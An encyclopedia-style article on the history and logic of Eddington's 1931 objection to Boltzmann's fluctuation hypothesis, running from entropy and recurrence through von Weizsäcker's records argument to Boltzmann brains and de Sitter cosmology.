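# Eddington's 1931 objection to Boltzmann's fluctuation hypothesis

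## Boltzmann's proposal that our world is a chance fluctuation, 1895–1897

Eddington's 1931 objection to Boltzmann's fluctuation hypothesis is an argument in physics and the philosophy of science about why the universe contains any order. In the 1890s the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann (1844–1906) suggested that the stars, the Earth and everything alive on it might be a chance departure from uniformity in a universe otherwise in thermal equilibrium, the condition in which nothing changes at large scale. The English astronomer Arthur Eddington replied, in a lecture that *Nature* printed in 1931, that if such a universe contained physicists, it would almost certainly have no more order than their existence requires. The dispute belongs to statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of heat and matter from the motions of very many particles, which Boltzmann was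 defending against its critics when he made his suggestion.

### Entropy and the odds of a fluctuation

A microstate of a gas in a sealed box is the exact position and motion of every molecule. Nobody can observe all of that, but people can measure coarser properties, such as the density and temperature in each part of the box. A macrostate is the set of all microstates that look the same at that coarse level. "Spread evenly through the box" is one macrostate and "all in the left half" is another. The first is enormously larger, because there are far more ways to scatter molecules over the whole box than to pack them into half of it.

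Entropy expresses this size on a logarithmic scale:

S = k log W

Here W measures how many microstates the macrostate contains, and k is Boltzmann's constant. The formula is engraved on Boltzmann's tombstone, although he never wrote it down (Uffink, *Boltzmann's Work in Statistical Physics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004). Thermal equilibrium is the macrostate of highest entropy. For a gas, it contains nearly all the possible microstates, which is why a gas that starts in one corner spreads out and stays spread out.

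A system in equilibrium need not stay there forever. A fluctuation is a chance departure from equilibrium to lower entropy. If equal volumes of microstates are equally probable, a macrostate with entropy S₂ is less probable than equilibrium, with entropy S₁, by the ratio of their volumes, W₂/W₁. Since W = e^(S/k), that ratio is e^(−ΔS/k), where ΔS = S₁ − S₂ is the drop in entropy. Carroll (2017) starts from the same rule in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, a paper about observers that fluctuations might produce.

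The exponential makes large fluctuations far rarer than small ones. If the box holds 100 molecules, each equally likely to be on the left or the right, the chance of finding at least 75 on the left is about one in 3.5 million, and the chance of finding all 100 there is about one in 10³⁰. The difference is much greater in a real gas, since Boltzmann took a cubic centimetre of air to contain about 10¹⁸ molecules.

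### The reversal and recurrence objections

The laws of mechanics work equally well in both directions of time. A film of colliding molecules, run backwards, still shows motion that obeys them. Yet gas escapes from an open bottle and does not return, and a hot body and a cold one reach a common temperature and do not separate into hot and cold again. In *Time's Arrow and Eddington's Challenge*, Price (2010) describes the puzzle as a numerical imbalance, in which processes that raise entropy are everywhere and the reverse processes are very rare or absent. This imbalance would need explaining even if somebody could reverse any particular process by hand.

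In 1872 Boltzmann believed he had derived the one-sidedness of entropy change. He defined a quantity H for a gas, in effect negative entropy, and argued that collisions between molecules can only make H fall until the gas reaches equilibrium. His former teacher Josef Loschmidt pointed out in 1876 that if every velocity in the gas were reversed, the gas would retrace its history and its entropy would fall, without breaking any law of mechanics. Boltzmann replied that such starting states are extremely improbable. Uffink finds this reply unsatisfactory because the reversed state should be exactly as probable as the state it came from. *Boltzmann's reply to the Loschmidt paradox* (2021), a commented translation, defends the reply as correct in its essentials.

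The recurrence objection came twenty years later from Ernst Zermelo, then an assistant to Max Planck in Berlin. It rests on a theorem that Henri Poincaré published in 1890. The theorem applies to a system of particles whose forces depend only on their positions, and whose positions and velocities cannot grow without limit. Apart from exceptional starting states, such a system will return arbitrarily close to its starting state again and again. This is because mechanical motion moves and distorts a small patch of microstates but leaves its volume unchanged. The total volume available is finite, so if the patch is followed at regular intervals, two of the successive patches must eventually overlap. They still overlap when both are run back in time together until the earlier one is the original patch, so some of the microstates that left the original patch have returned to it.

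Entropy depends only on the state of the system, so if it rises after the start, it must fall again before the system returns to its initial state. No law of permanent increase can then hold. Zermelo (1896), in *On a Theorem of Dynamics and the Mechanical Theory of Heat*, concluded that physicists would have to reformulate either the mechanical theory of heat or the second law of thermodynamics (the law that the entropy of an isolated system never decreases), or give up the mechanical theory. Poincaré had also seen the implication. In a passage that Carroll quotes, he wrote that "it will suffice to have a little patience" to watch heat pass from a cold body to a warm one.

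Boltzmann accepted the recurrence theorem but denied that it undermined his theory. In his reply of March 1896, which Stephen Brush later translated, he compared Zermelo to a dice player who calculates that a run of 1000 ones is possible, has never seen such a run, and decides that his dice must be loaded. He also estimated how long the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, with some 2 × 10²⁷ collisions a second, would take to all return close to their original positions and velocities. The answer was a number of seconds with "many trillions of digits". For comparison, he imagined that every star visible through the best telescope had as many planets as the Sun, that each planet had as many people as the Earth, and that each person lived a trillion years. The total number of seconds in all those lives would have fewer than 50 digits.

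### The entropy curve

Boltzmann based this answer on a graph of H against time for an imagined gas, left alone in a rigid container for an indefinitely long time. He called the graph the H-curve. Its peaks are moments of low entropy, so turning it upside down gives a curve of entropy, which stays almost flat at its highest value and very rarely dips. The probability of a dip falls very fast as its depth increases.

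Boltzmann gave a simple model of the H-curve in a short paper dated Christmas 1897, which Shim (2025) translated in *A commented translation of Boltzmann's work, "Ueber die sogenannte H-Curve"*. Someone draws balls from an urn that holds equal numbers of black and white, putting each ball back before the next draw, and plots how far the share of white balls departs from a half in every stretch of n consecutive draws. Most of the plot stays near zero. It reaches its full height only where all n balls have the same colour, which for large n is extremely improbable in any given stretch. But in about 2000 × 2ⁿ draws, this should happen about 4000 times, and smaller departures will be much more common. The plot also has the same statistical character in both directions, as a curve from time-symmetric mechanics ought to have.

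Uffink points out that Boltzmann never proved that a real gas has a curve of this shape, although he wrote as if he had. The urn is an analogy, and for a gas the claim depends on how the gas moves among its microstates, which is hard to establish. Boltzmann's fluctuation hypothesis and Eddington's reply both depend on the curve, so one can grant it when considering their disagreement.

### Assumption A

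The long recurrence time explains why nobody sees entropy fall spontaneously in a jar of air, but not why entropy is low enough now to increase. In March 1896 Boltzmann declined to explain this. He thought we could no more say why the bodies around us are in so improbable a state than why phenomena occur at all. Zermelo objected in a second paper that the mechanical theory could yield irreversibility only with a new physical assumption about initial states, which would assume what was supposed to be proved.

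Boltzmann made such an assumption, which he labeled A, in his second reply, dated December 1896 and printed in 1897. He assumed that the universe, or at least a very large part of it around us, "started from a very improbable state" and is still in an improbable one. If so, any smaller system that an experimenter isolates from the universe is likely to be in an improbable state at first and will then move to more probable states. Boltzmann said that assumption A could not be proved, but he didn't consider this a fault, because a principle used to explain other things can't be expected to have an explanation itself. The modern successor to assumption A is the past hypothesis, which holds that the universe began with very low entropy.

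Boltzmann held that if one assumes nothing about the universe, a system cut off from it should already be at equilibrium. In the few cases where it is not, he wrote, its state will almost always pass to a more probable one whether one follows it forwards or backwards in time.

### The fluctuation hypothesis

By then Boltzmann had already published a different answer. In 1894 and 1895 several British physicists were arguing in *Nature* over what his H-theorem proved. One of them, Edward Culverwell, objected that if the theorem were true, all the energy in the universe should have dissipated by now. In his reply of February 1895, which appears in his collected papers, the *Wissenschaftliche Abhandlungen* (1909), Boltzmann agreed that the universe tends toward that state. He called the question of why it has not yet reached that state a "Salisburian mystery", after Lord Salisbury, who had recently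 lectured the British Association on how much of nature remained unexplained. He closed the letter with "an idea of my old assistant, Dr. Schuetz".

The proposal assumes that the universe as a whole is, and always will be, in thermal equilibrium. Any one region has only a tiny chance of being far from equilibrium at a given moment, but the more regions there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them is. Suppose our world requires an entropy drop of ΔS, which a given region has a chance of order p = e^(−ΔS/k) of undergoing, and suppose the universe has M such regions, independent of one another. The expected number of worlds like ours is Mp, and the chance of at least one is about 1 − e^(−Mp), which is close to certainty once M is several times larger than e^(ΔS/k). Boltzmann anticipated the objection that this number of regions is absurdly large. He wrote that people may be unable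 to imagine how improbable our world is, but asked whether they can imagine how small a part of the universe it is. More time also makes such a fluctuation more likely, since any region will undergo one eventually, and in the 1897 paper he assumed a universe vast in both age and size.

A large M ensures that some region is in such a state, but it does not make it likely that a region picked in advance is. Boltzmann's 1895 statement that the probability of our world being as it is is "no longer small" overlooks this difference. His remarks about life suggest the missing step. He wrote that the summits of the H-curve would represent "the worlds where visible motion and life exist", and in 1897 he described the universe in equilibrium as "dead". Since nobody exists in the dead regions to observe them, anyone who asks why their world is in such a state must be inside a fluctuation. Boltzmann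 left this step largely to the reader. Carroll regards it as arguably the first use in modern science of the anthropic principle, the rule that one should allow for the fact that observers can find themselves only where observers can exist.

Boltzmann still had to explain the direction of time. Entropy falls on one side of a dip and rises on the other, and neither direction is favoured overall. Across the whole universe, as many worlds should therefore be moving away from equilibrium as towards it, and half of all inhabitants might be expected to see the second law violated. In the 1897 paper, Boltzmann answered that "past" and "future" are like "up" and "down". Space at large has no "down", but people anywhere on the Earth's surface use the word for the direction of the Earth's centre. In the same way, living beings on either side of the dip will call the less probable states the past and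 the more probable ones the future, so they will always find lower entropy in what they call the past. *Boltzmann's H-theorem, its limitations, and the birth of (fully) statistical mechanics* (2008) points out that this lets the second law hold in every inhabited world without any special beginning for the universe, but requires time to point in opposite directions on opposite slopes.

The hypothesis appealed to Boltzmann because he saw no other way to understand the second law, and the running-down of each single world, without supposing that the whole universe changes in one direction from a definite beginning to a definite end. He answered the objection that it is wasteful to imagine so much dead universe for the sake of a small living part by recalling a person who refused to believe that the Sun is so far away because this would mean so much empty space and so little life.

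### How firmly Boltzmann held it

Readers of these papers disagree about how seriously Boltzmann took the fluctuation hypothesis. Goldstein (2001), in *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics*, observes that the 1897 paper opens with assumption A but advocates the hypothesis in its fourth section, so the opening is probably not a repudiation of it. *Anthropic Reasoning in Cosmology*, a historical study, goes further and says that Boltzmann found assumption A very unpleasant and considered the equilibrium universe the best picture available. Bricmont (1996), however, in *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?*, sees indications that Boltzmann did not take the fluctuation theory too seriously.

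Boltzmann's texts support Bricmont's reading somewhat better. Boltzmann called assumption A "a comprehensible physical explanation", which is hard to reconcile with a strong distaste for it. By contrast, he presented the fluctuation hypothesis as something for those who wish "to give in to their natural impulses", warned against extending our pictures of the world beyond experience, and added that whether to indulge in such speculation is a matter of taste. A year later, in the paper that Shim translated, he explained irreversibility by an ordered initial state of the world and left out fluctuations of the universe. He kept his point that a person in a world that ran backwards would notice nothing odd and would just exchange the words "past" and "future". The papers show that Boltzmann thought the hypothesis coherent and rather liked it, but never asserted that it was true.

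Boltzmann was much firmer about the rarity of deep dips in entropy. In a follow-up letter of April 1895 he adopted Culverwell's image of the H-curve as a row of inverted trees, nearly all of them extremely low, and wrote that the improbability of a tree "increases enormously with its height". He relied on this in his reply to Zermelo, who had objected that not every point on the curve can be a maximum. Boltzmann agreed, but replied that very high points mostly are, because a moment of unusually low entropy is far more likely to lie at the bottom of a dip of that depth than partway along the side of a deeper one.

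That is hard to reconcile with the fourth section of the same paper, where living beings look back from a low-entropy present to a past of even lower entropy. By Boltzmann's rule, a world picked out only by its present entropy should be at or near the bottom of its dip, with higher entropy both before and after. Carroll remarks that Boltzmann does not seem to have noticed the flaw. In 1931, Eddington applied the rule to the fluctuation that was supposed to contain us.

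## Eddington's argument in the 1931 lecture

Eddington gave the lecture on 5 January 1931 as his presidential address to the Mathematical Association, a British body of mathematics teachers. *Nature* printed it as a supplement on 21 March. The *Mathematical Gazette* also published it that year, as *The End of the World (From the Standpoint of Mathematical Physics)*, with a slightly longer opening in which Eddington apologised for promising to speak about the end of the world without saying "which end".

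In the model of the universe that Eddington accepted, space is expanding and curves back on itself like the surface of a sphere, so a traveller never reaches an edge, but time is open in both directions. Anyone looking for the end of the world must therefore choose a direction in time, and the wrong choice leads to the beginning. People ordinarily rely on consciousness to know which direction is the future, but Eddington called it "too disreputable a witness to trust in mathematical physics". He wanted a signpost in the physical world, and the only one he could find was entropy, which he described as a measure of disorganisation. If an isolated system's entropy differs between two moments, the later moment is the one with greater entropy.

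Biological evolution does not contradict this rule, because organisms become organised at the expense of their surroundings. Eddington remarked that a person cut off from food, drink and air soon reaches a state that anyone would recognise as disorganisation. The universe as a whole becomes more disorganised until it reaches thermal equilibrium. Time still extends beyond that point, but nothing physical distinguishes its two directions. Eddington regarded this state as the end of the world, and he thought consciousness would disappear before the universe reached it.

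### Anti-chance

Eddington argued that if we follow time backwards, the world becomes more and more organised, until we reach a moment when its matter and energy were as organised as possible. Nothing can come before that moment, so it is a beginning. Eddington disliked this conclusion but saw no way to avoid it. He put the odds against the present arrangement of the world having arisen by chance at "multillions" to one, a word he used for numbers of the order of 10^(10^10) or larger. He acknowledged that others might speak of design or purpose here, but he preferred the noncommittal name "anti-chance" for this departure from randomness.

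Physicists do not allow anti-chance into their laws. They assume that chance governs the interactions of billions of atoms, and experiments support this assumption. The order must then enter through the boundary conditions, the facts about a system's state that the laws leave open. In Eddington's metaphor, physicists sweep anti-chance away from the problems they are working on, and only someone who calculates back through billions of years finds the sweepings piled up "like a high wall" at the beginning of time.

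Eddington had prepared part of this argument three years earlier in *The nature of the physical world* (Eddington, 1928). There he considered the chance that some 10²⁴ molecules of air, released from one half of a vessel, would all return to it. He thought it more likely that an army of monkeys would type all the books in the British Museum. In a passage that Price quotes from the same book, Eddington wrote that the organisation of the universe "could not occur fortuitously".

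Those odds are low enough that anyone watching a vessel of air can ignore the possibility, but in a universe with unlimited time, an event with any fixed chance above zero should happen sooner or later. Eddington addressed this argument in 1931.

### The loophole

Eddington called the reply a loophole and said that it had found favour with "a number of scientific workers", but he did not name them or mention Boltzmann. He returned to these subjects in *New Pathways in Science* (1935), where he indexed anti-chance and fluctuations of entropy but not Boltzmann. Still, the loophole has all the main parts of Boltzmann's hypothesis, including the claim that people on either slope of a fluctuation will call the direction of increasing entropy the future. Price reads the lecture as an answer to Boltzmann and Schuetz. He is right about the content, although Eddington's phrasing suggests that he was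 thinking of people advocating the idea at the time.

Eddington illustrated the idea with his own audience. After the universe reaches equilibrium, infinite time remains, and its atoms will take up every possible arrangement. Some will eventually form a copy of the lecture room, with a copy of Eddington making the same sounds and copies of his listeners "in the same stages of attention or somnolence". This mock meeting would occur infinitely many times. Eddington added in a footnote that he hoped the expansion of the universe would prevent it.

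Eddington's first objection used the example of a kettle of water on a fire. There is a tiny chance that the water will freeze, and if people go on heating kettles forever, one of them will some day find ice. Eddington said that if this happened to him, he would not accept chance as the explanation and would sooner believe that a demon had interfered. If he could think of no other explanation, he would have to choose between two coincidences. Either the laws of nature hold and the water froze by chance, or there are no laws and every observation that seemed to confirm them did so by chance. He chose the second because he judged it less improbable. He said that his whole reason for accepting the laws "rests on the assumption that improbable coincidences do not happen", at least in his own experience.

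The kettle example doesn't refute the fluctuation hypothesis, because the cook would have been in the kitchen whether or not the water froze, whereas nobody would be asking about the universe if no large fluctuation had occurred. Eddington recognised this difference and warned his audience of "a trap for the unwary". If fluctuations as large as the present one exist for only 1/x of all time, it does not follow that the odds were x to 1 against there being one in 1931. That year is not a random date, because it belongs to a period in which beings can speculate about the universe, and such beings could not exist in equilibrium. Eddington therefore allowed supporters of the hypothesis to leave out all the time in which fluctuations are too small for the "development and existence of mathematical physicists". He said this makes x much smaller, "but the odds are still overpowering".

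Eddington then gave two versions of what chance alone would lead us to expect. In the crude version, the universe at any given date is almost certainly close to complete disorganisation. In the amended version, a universe containing mathematical physicists is practically certain to show, "at any assigned date", the "maximum disorganisation which is not inconsistent with the existence of such creatures". He thought it quite clear that neither version describes the actual universe.

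### The argument in four premises

Eddington's argument against the loophole takes up about a paragraph. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. Over a long enough time, a universe in equilibrium spends a share of its time in each macrostate in proportion to the volume of microstates it contains. A fluctuation that lowers the entropy by ΔS therefore has a probability of order e^(−ΔS/k).
2. The only condition we may impose on the fluctuation in advance is that mathematical physicists exist in it.
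3. If the hypothesis is true, we should expect to find the most probable state that meets this condition.
4. We observe far more order than that.

If all four hold, chance fluctuation is almost certainly not the explanation of our world.

The third premise depends on a short calculation. Suppose that physicists cannot exist unless entropy is lower than its equilibrium value by at least ΔS_min, and that our world is lower still, by ΔS_min + D. The probability of the larger drop relative to the smaller one is

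e^(−(ΔS_min + D)/k) / e^(−ΔS_min/k) = e^(−D/k)

ΔS_min cancels out, so the improbability of physicists existing doesn't affect the ratio, which depends only on D, the order in excess of what they need. The ratio is largest when D is zero, so the most probable state with physicists in it is the minimal fluctuation, the smallest departure from equilibrium that allows them to exist. Because k is so small, even a little excess order makes a state much less probable. If D is one joule per kelvin, slightly less than the entropy that a gram of ice gains when it melts, the ratio is about one in 10^(3×10²²).

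The earlier box of 100 molecules shows the same effect. Let "physicists exist" mean that at least 70 molecules are on the left, and let "our ordered world" mean that at least 90 are. The box meets the first condition about one time in 25,000 and the second about one time in 6.5 × 10¹⁶, where 6.5 × 10¹⁶ corresponds to Eddington's x. Counting only the time with physicists reduces x to about 2.6 × 10¹². This is a great reduction, as he said, but when at least 70 molecules are on the left, the chance that at least 90 are is still only about 4 in 10¹³. Under the same condition, the chance of exactly 70 is about 0.59, and the chance of 70, 71 or 72 is about 0.94. The probability is concentrated near the threshold because each count above 70 is less than half as likely as the count before it, with 71 being 30/71 times as likely as 70.

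Eddington relied on the first premise in the lecture without stating it. He had explained in his 1928 book that entropy measures organisation by the improbability of its arising by coincidence, expressed on a more convenient scale. The second premise limits what supporters of the hypothesis may leave out. They explain why we are in such an unusual place by pointing out that observers need order, but this explains only as much order as observers need. Any further order must be attributed to chance, with the improbability given by the formula.

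Eddington offered no evidence for the fourth premise, but his lecture contained some. He had told his audience about the spiral nebulae, galaxies so far away that the expansion of space carries them apart almost undisturbed by their mutual gravity. It is hard to see why physicists on Earth should need any of these galaxies in order to exist.

### The heap at the beginning of time

Eddington concluded that we are "driven to admit anti-chance", and that the best thing to do with it is to sweep it into a heap at the beginning of time. This is close to Boltzmann's assumption A, that the universe started from a very improbable state. Eddington added an argument that the main alternative fails.

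Eddington said he would have welcomed a genuine escape. H. T. H. Piaggio, a mathematician who commented on the lecture in the same issue of Nature, suggested that the second law might have exceptions. The American physicist Robert Millikan believed that cosmic rays were produced when hydrogen formed heavy elements in interstellar space, and Piaggio took this as a hint that the universe might be rewinding somewhere. Millikan's explanation turned out to be wrong.

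The best-known response concerned Eddington's distaste for a beginning, which he had called "repugnant to me". *Georges Lemaitre and the Foundations of Big Bang Cosmology* (2020) attributes this distaste to his view that the world is far from a chance gathering of atoms. In the lecture, however, Eddington used that view as part of his case for a beginning and gave no reason for his distaste.

Georges Lemaître, the Belgian priest and physicist whose work on the expanding universe Eddington had praised in the lecture, replied in *The Beginning of the World* (Lemaître, 1931), a letter to *Nature* dated 9 May. He started from two principles: the total energy of the universe is constant and comes in separate quanta, and the number of quanta is always increasing. The further back in time one goes, the fewer quanta there must be, until perhaps a single quantum holds all the energy. Lemaître held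 that space and time are statistical notions that have no meaning for a single quantum. They would become meaningful only after it had divided many times, so the world would have begun "a little before the beginning of space and time". He thought a beginning so unlike the present order of nature was not at all repugnant.

Lemaître pictured the first quantum as a unique atom with the mass of the whole universe, which broke up by a kind of radioactive decay. He later called it the primeval atom. According to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2026), the scientific community was not ready for the proposal. Lemaître did not discuss fluctuations in the letter, but his picture suggests what Eddington's heap might have looked like, since energy in a single packet has not yet been dispersed.

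The philosopher David Albert named the past hypothesis in 2000. By then cosmologists knew much more about the beginning of the universe. Price reports that matter was spread very evenly through space about 100,000 years after the big bang, and that as far as anyone knows, this evenness alone accounts for all the low entropy we observe. Where gravity dominates, matter tends to clump together, so an even distribution is ordered and very far from equilibrium, unlike a gas spread evenly through a box. Stars and galaxies formed as this matter collapsed, and most of the irreversible processes we know depend on the Sun.

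The British mathematical physicist Roger Penrose estimated how special this starting state was by comparing it with one in which the same matter had formed black holes, which have enormous entropy. He put the odds of such a smooth arrangement at 1 in 10^(10^123), which is a 1 followed by 10^123 zeros.

Price considers the smoothness of the early universe a major puzzle, and the only one left to solve in explaining why entropy increases. He acknowledges that others doubt whether it needs explaining, as Boltzmann did with assumption A. The doubt has some force against Penrose's figure. In the fluctuation hypothesis, the probability of a state is the share of time that an everlasting universe spends in it. If the universe had a beginning, there was no earlier time in which its starting state could have been rare, so anyone who calls that state improbable needs another reason for using the same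 measure. Eddington's argument avoids this difficulty because he used the measure only against a hypothesis whose supporters already relied on it.

### What Eddington did not say

Eddington spoke of physicists in the plural and of the state of the universe they live in. He did not say how few of them there might be or how they came to exist. Later writers have nevertheless often credited him with a more startling claim. Carroll (2008), in *What if Time Really Exists?*, quotes the amended assertion and says that for Eddington it meant "a single mathematical physicist", suddenly assembled out of the surrounding radiation.

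Carroll's version follows if the only requirement is that a physicist exists at the assigned date, and if a lone physicist needs a smaller fluctuation than a populated planet. Eddington's wording is less clear about the requirement. In the amended assertion he mentions only the existence of physicists, but a few lines earlier he had written of their "development and existence". If development means growing up, or evolving from simpler creatures, a physicist who forms suddenly from radiation does not meet the requirement, and the minimal fluctuation must be large enough to include the physicist's history.

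Eddington counted dates rather than observers. He claimed that at nearly all the dates when a universe contains physicists, it is in the most disorganised state that permits them. Someone who reasons as if drawn at random from all physicists would instead give more weight to dates with more physicists. In the box of molecules, a state with at least 90 on the left would need about 1.5 trillion times as many physicists as a state with exactly 70 for the two to carry equal weight. With the entropies of real matter, the required ratio is far too large for any population to supply, so Eddington's conclusion would still hold under this different calculation.

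Price goes beyond the text in a different way, taking the amended assertion to mean that the physicists' world will almost certainly contain very little of the ordered past they believe they have. Eddington made no claim about their past or their memories, although he had described chance copies of his audience, complete with their states of attention. He had also pointed out that fluctuations would reach the present level of order countless times before one reached the level of a second ago.

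## From physicists to false records and lone brains, 1933–2004

Eddington let supporters of the fluctuation hypothesis assume only that physicists exist, and then objected that we observe far more order than physicists need. A supporter could answer that we also know that the Earth has oceans and that libraries are full of books, so we should consider only the fluctuations that contain all of these things. Then none of the order around us today would be more than we had assumed. In 1939 the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker published an argument that shows why this answer fails. The answer accounts for the order we see today, but it requires us to give up our account of the past.

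### Von Weizsäcker on records

Von Weizsäcker's paper, which Drieschner (2014) reprints in *Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker*, discusses Boltzmann's hypothesis without mentioning Eddington. It starts from a symmetry that Boltzmann's reply to Zermelo already implied. If we know only that a system has low entropy now, its entropy was almost certainly higher before and will be higher later. Von Weizsäcker wrote that anyone who applied this reasoning to the unobserved past would have to infer that porridge had warmed itself by cooling its surroundings, and that stars had absorbed light from all sides instead of emitting it.

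A model named after the physicists Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest makes the symmetry easy to calculate. At each step, one randomly chosen molecule in the earlier box of 100 moves to the other side. Suppose this has gone on for a very long time and 70 molecules are now on the left. The next molecule comes from the left with probability 0.7, leaving 69 there, and from the right with probability 0.3, making 71. The expected number on the left after one step is 0.7 × 69 + 0.3 × 71 = 69.6.

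One step ago, the box must have had either 71 or 69 on the left. At equilibrium, 71 is 30/71 times as common as 70, and a box with 71 goes to 70 with probability 71/100. The product of these two numbers, 0.3, is the probability that the box came from 71. It came from 69 with probability 0.7, so the expected number one step earlier is also 69.6. The expected excess over 50 shrinks by 2 per cent with each step into the past or future, so the expected number is about 57 both fifty steps ago and fifty steps from now.

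The backward calculation no longer holds if somebody set up the box. If all 100 molecules were on the left 46 steps ago, we should expect about 70 there now, and the number was probably higher one step ago. We should therefore infer different pasts from the same present count, depending on how the box started.

Von Weizsäcker applied this to records of the past, which he called documents. A page of writing is too special an arrangement of matter to be an accident, so we infer that something still more special, a person able to write, came before it. That inference assumes that even less probable states came before the page, but in a universe of chance fluctuations they usually did not. The state of our world some time after its entropy minimum, complete in every detail and including records of what has happened since, is much more probable than the minimum itself. Far more worlds therefore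 reach that later state directly by fluctuation than pass through the minimum first, so in most worlds that contain the records, the recorded events never happened.

The same reasoning applies to any later moment, up to the present. Von Weizsäcker concluded that by far the most probable situation is that entropy is at its minimum now and that the past we infer from documents "is an illusion".

Von Weizsäcker did not believe this conclusion. He held that experience presupposes a settled past and an open future, so applying probability to the past is strictly meaningless, and he thought the absurd result illustrated the mistake. His account of the second law required only some past state out of equilibrium, and he suggested that thin, uniform hydrogen, at rest and at absolute zero 10¹⁰ years ago, would probably be enough. His argument against Boltzmann does not depend on his view of time, because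 supporters of the fluctuation hypothesis already attribute our past to chance, and he only had to apply their probabilities consistently.

Price illustrates the argument with Shakespeare's works, imagining a universe with many fluctuations that each contain everything we see around us, including modern editions of the plays. Entropy was much lower in the sixteenth century than it is now, so a fluctuation deep enough to include that century is exponentially rarer than one that reaches only the present. If we choose one of these fluctuations at random, its copies of the plays almost certainly formed by chance in the recent past, without an author.

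Price also describes the fluctuation in reverse, starting in what we call the future. Our bodies and books must first assemble themselves out of their own decay products, which is extremely unlikely, although our existence shows it happened. For the fluctuation to extend back to Shakespeare's time, several billion more people would have to assemble themselves from dust.

### Feynman's test by prediction

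In his introductory physics lectures at Caltech in the early 1960s, the American physicist Richard Feynman gave a version of the objection that concerns what people will see next, which they can check, unlike the past. He took the order we have already found as given and asked what we should expect when we look somewhere new. If the world is a fluctuation, we should expect disorder, because any further order would make the fluctuation exponentially less probable. In a passage that Carroll quotes, Feynman said that "we would not expect order anywhere but where we have just noticed it".

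For example, suppose someone checks 50 of the 100 molecules in a box at equilibrium and finds them all on the left. The positions of the other 50 are independent of these, so only about 25 of them should be on the left. The chance that all of the other 50 are there is about one in 10¹⁵. If somebody had pushed the gas into the left half beforehand, it would not be surprising to find the rest there too.

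Astronomers repeat this test whenever they look farther into space, and they keep finding stars and galaxies. Price notes that we can now observe vastly more of the universe than Boltzmann's contemporaries could, and that entropy seems to be low all the way out. Feynman concluded that the universe is not a fluctuation and that its order is left over from the conditions when things started, although he admitted physicists did not understand the logic behind this. Ćirković reports in *Anthropic Fluctuations vs. Weak Anthropic Principle* that Feynman called the fluctuation picture "ridiculous" in 1965 because it requires a much larger fluctuation than intelligent observers need.

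The 1965 complaint is essentially Eddington's, although *The Thermodynamical Arrow of Time*, a later paper on Boltzmann's hypothesis, calls it "Feynman's argument". Ćirković points out that nobody knows how large a fluctuation life requires. He cites a 1973 study by Barry Collins and Stephen Hawking, who argued that some properties of the universe on the largest scales are necessary for our existence. This difficulty affects the prediction in the lectures less, because Feynman started from the order already seen and did not have to say how much of it observers need.

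But the prediction has its own weakness, because once someone has looked and found order, the result survives only in records and memories, and von Weizsäcker's argument applies to those. In the great majority of fluctuations containing an astronomer who remembers a lifetime of successful observations, that lifetime never happened. Ćirković therefore thinks that a supporter can answer the objection about size only by accepting that nearly all our evidence is false.

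### From a lone observer to a lone brain

If the evidence can be false, the fluctuation need not contain the stars and libraries, only someone who believes in them. The Soviet physicists Matvei Bronstein and Lev Landau had come close to this idea in 1933. Von Weizsäcker reports in a footnote that they considered an observer without a surrounding world. A fluctuation would produce such an observer far more often than the entire world known to us, so the hypothesis does not explain why we observe such an enormous fluctuation. Von Weizsäcker does not say what this observer would remember or how small it could be.

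The British cosmologist John Barrow and the American physicist Frank Tipler returned to Boltzmann's hypothesis in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), where they called it the "anthropic fluctuation picture". Ćirković objects to the name. As he understands the anthropic principle, we can learn about real conditions in our part of the universe from our existence, whereas in the fluctuation picture most of what we think we know about those conditions is wrong.

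In *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?* (1996), Bricmont described the extreme case. He argued that, on the fluctuation theory, the most probable assumption is that one's own brain has just fluctuated out of equilibrium in a small region of space. No stars, planets or other people would exist, and the states of the brain's neurons would encode all one's perceptions and memories. Bricmont called this a scientific version of solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists. Such a brain is improbable, but far more probable than a fluctuation that produces the whole observed universe with the same brain in it.

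Bricmont combined the two earlier changes to Eddington's condition. He removed the observer's surroundings, as Bronstein and Landau had, and kept the apparent evidence of a past, as von Weizsäcker had. Physicists now call the result a Boltzmann brain, an observer formed by a fluctuation who seems to remember a past that did not happen.

Evolution is far more likely to make a brain than the chance collision of particles is, but Carroll argues that this holds only on a planet already far from equilibrium. Life on Earth depends on the very low entropy of the early universe. If the universe started at equilibrium, a chance fluctuation would have to produce that early state, or at least the Earth's biosphere, before evolution could begin. Such a fluctuation is enormously less likely than one that produces a single brain directly.

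Carroll also points out that a typical Boltzmann brain would form slowly rather than in a flash. The molecules in the urn are as likely to approach a count of 70 by a given route as to leave it by the same route in reverse, and most large fluctuations have the same symmetry. A brain in empty space would freeze and then slowly fall apart, so a Boltzmann brain would typically form in the reverse order, its pieces gradually coming together and then warming up. This slow assembly would not make its memories better evidence, since under the laws of physics its behaviour depends on its present state, however that state came about.

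### Why the problem returned to cosmology

For most of the twentieth century, lone brains were only a way to show what was wrong with Boltzmann's hypothesis. Cosmologists had stopped believing in an eternal universe at equilibrium, and the models they used instead made large fluctuations unlikely. If the expanding universe eventually collapsed, it would probably not last long enough to produce even one Boltzmann brain. If it expanded forever, its matter would thin out until there was nothing left to form a brain.

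In 1998 astronomers found strong evidence that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The simplest explanation is a positive cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that does not thin out as space expands. If it stays constant, the universe will approach de Sitter space, in which ordinary matter has dispersed but the expansion continues to accelerate. Every observer there has a horizon some 10¹⁰ light-years away, and light from beyond it can never reach them.

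Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking had shown in the 1970s that such a horizon gives off thermal radiation, much as a black hole does. For the observed cosmological constant, Carroll puts the energy corresponding to its temperature at about 10⁻³³ electronvolts, which is equivalent to about 10⁻²⁹ degrees above absolute zero. The temperature never falls further, so the far future of our universe may resemble the warm box at equilibrium that Boltzmann imagined.

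In 2002 the physicists Lisa Dyson, Matthew Kleban and Leonard Susskind argued that this resemblance has serious consequences. As Carroll explains their argument, the horizon has an entropy proportional to its area, about 10¹²² times Boltzmann's constant. They adopted the view that everything an observer could ever describe is inside the horizon or encoded on it, which means the whole system has only about e^(10^122) independent quantum states. A quantum system with finitely many states obeys a counterpart of the recurrence theorem that Zermelo had used against Boltzmann, so it can't settle permanently into equilibrium and will eventually fluctuate into low-entropy states of every kind.

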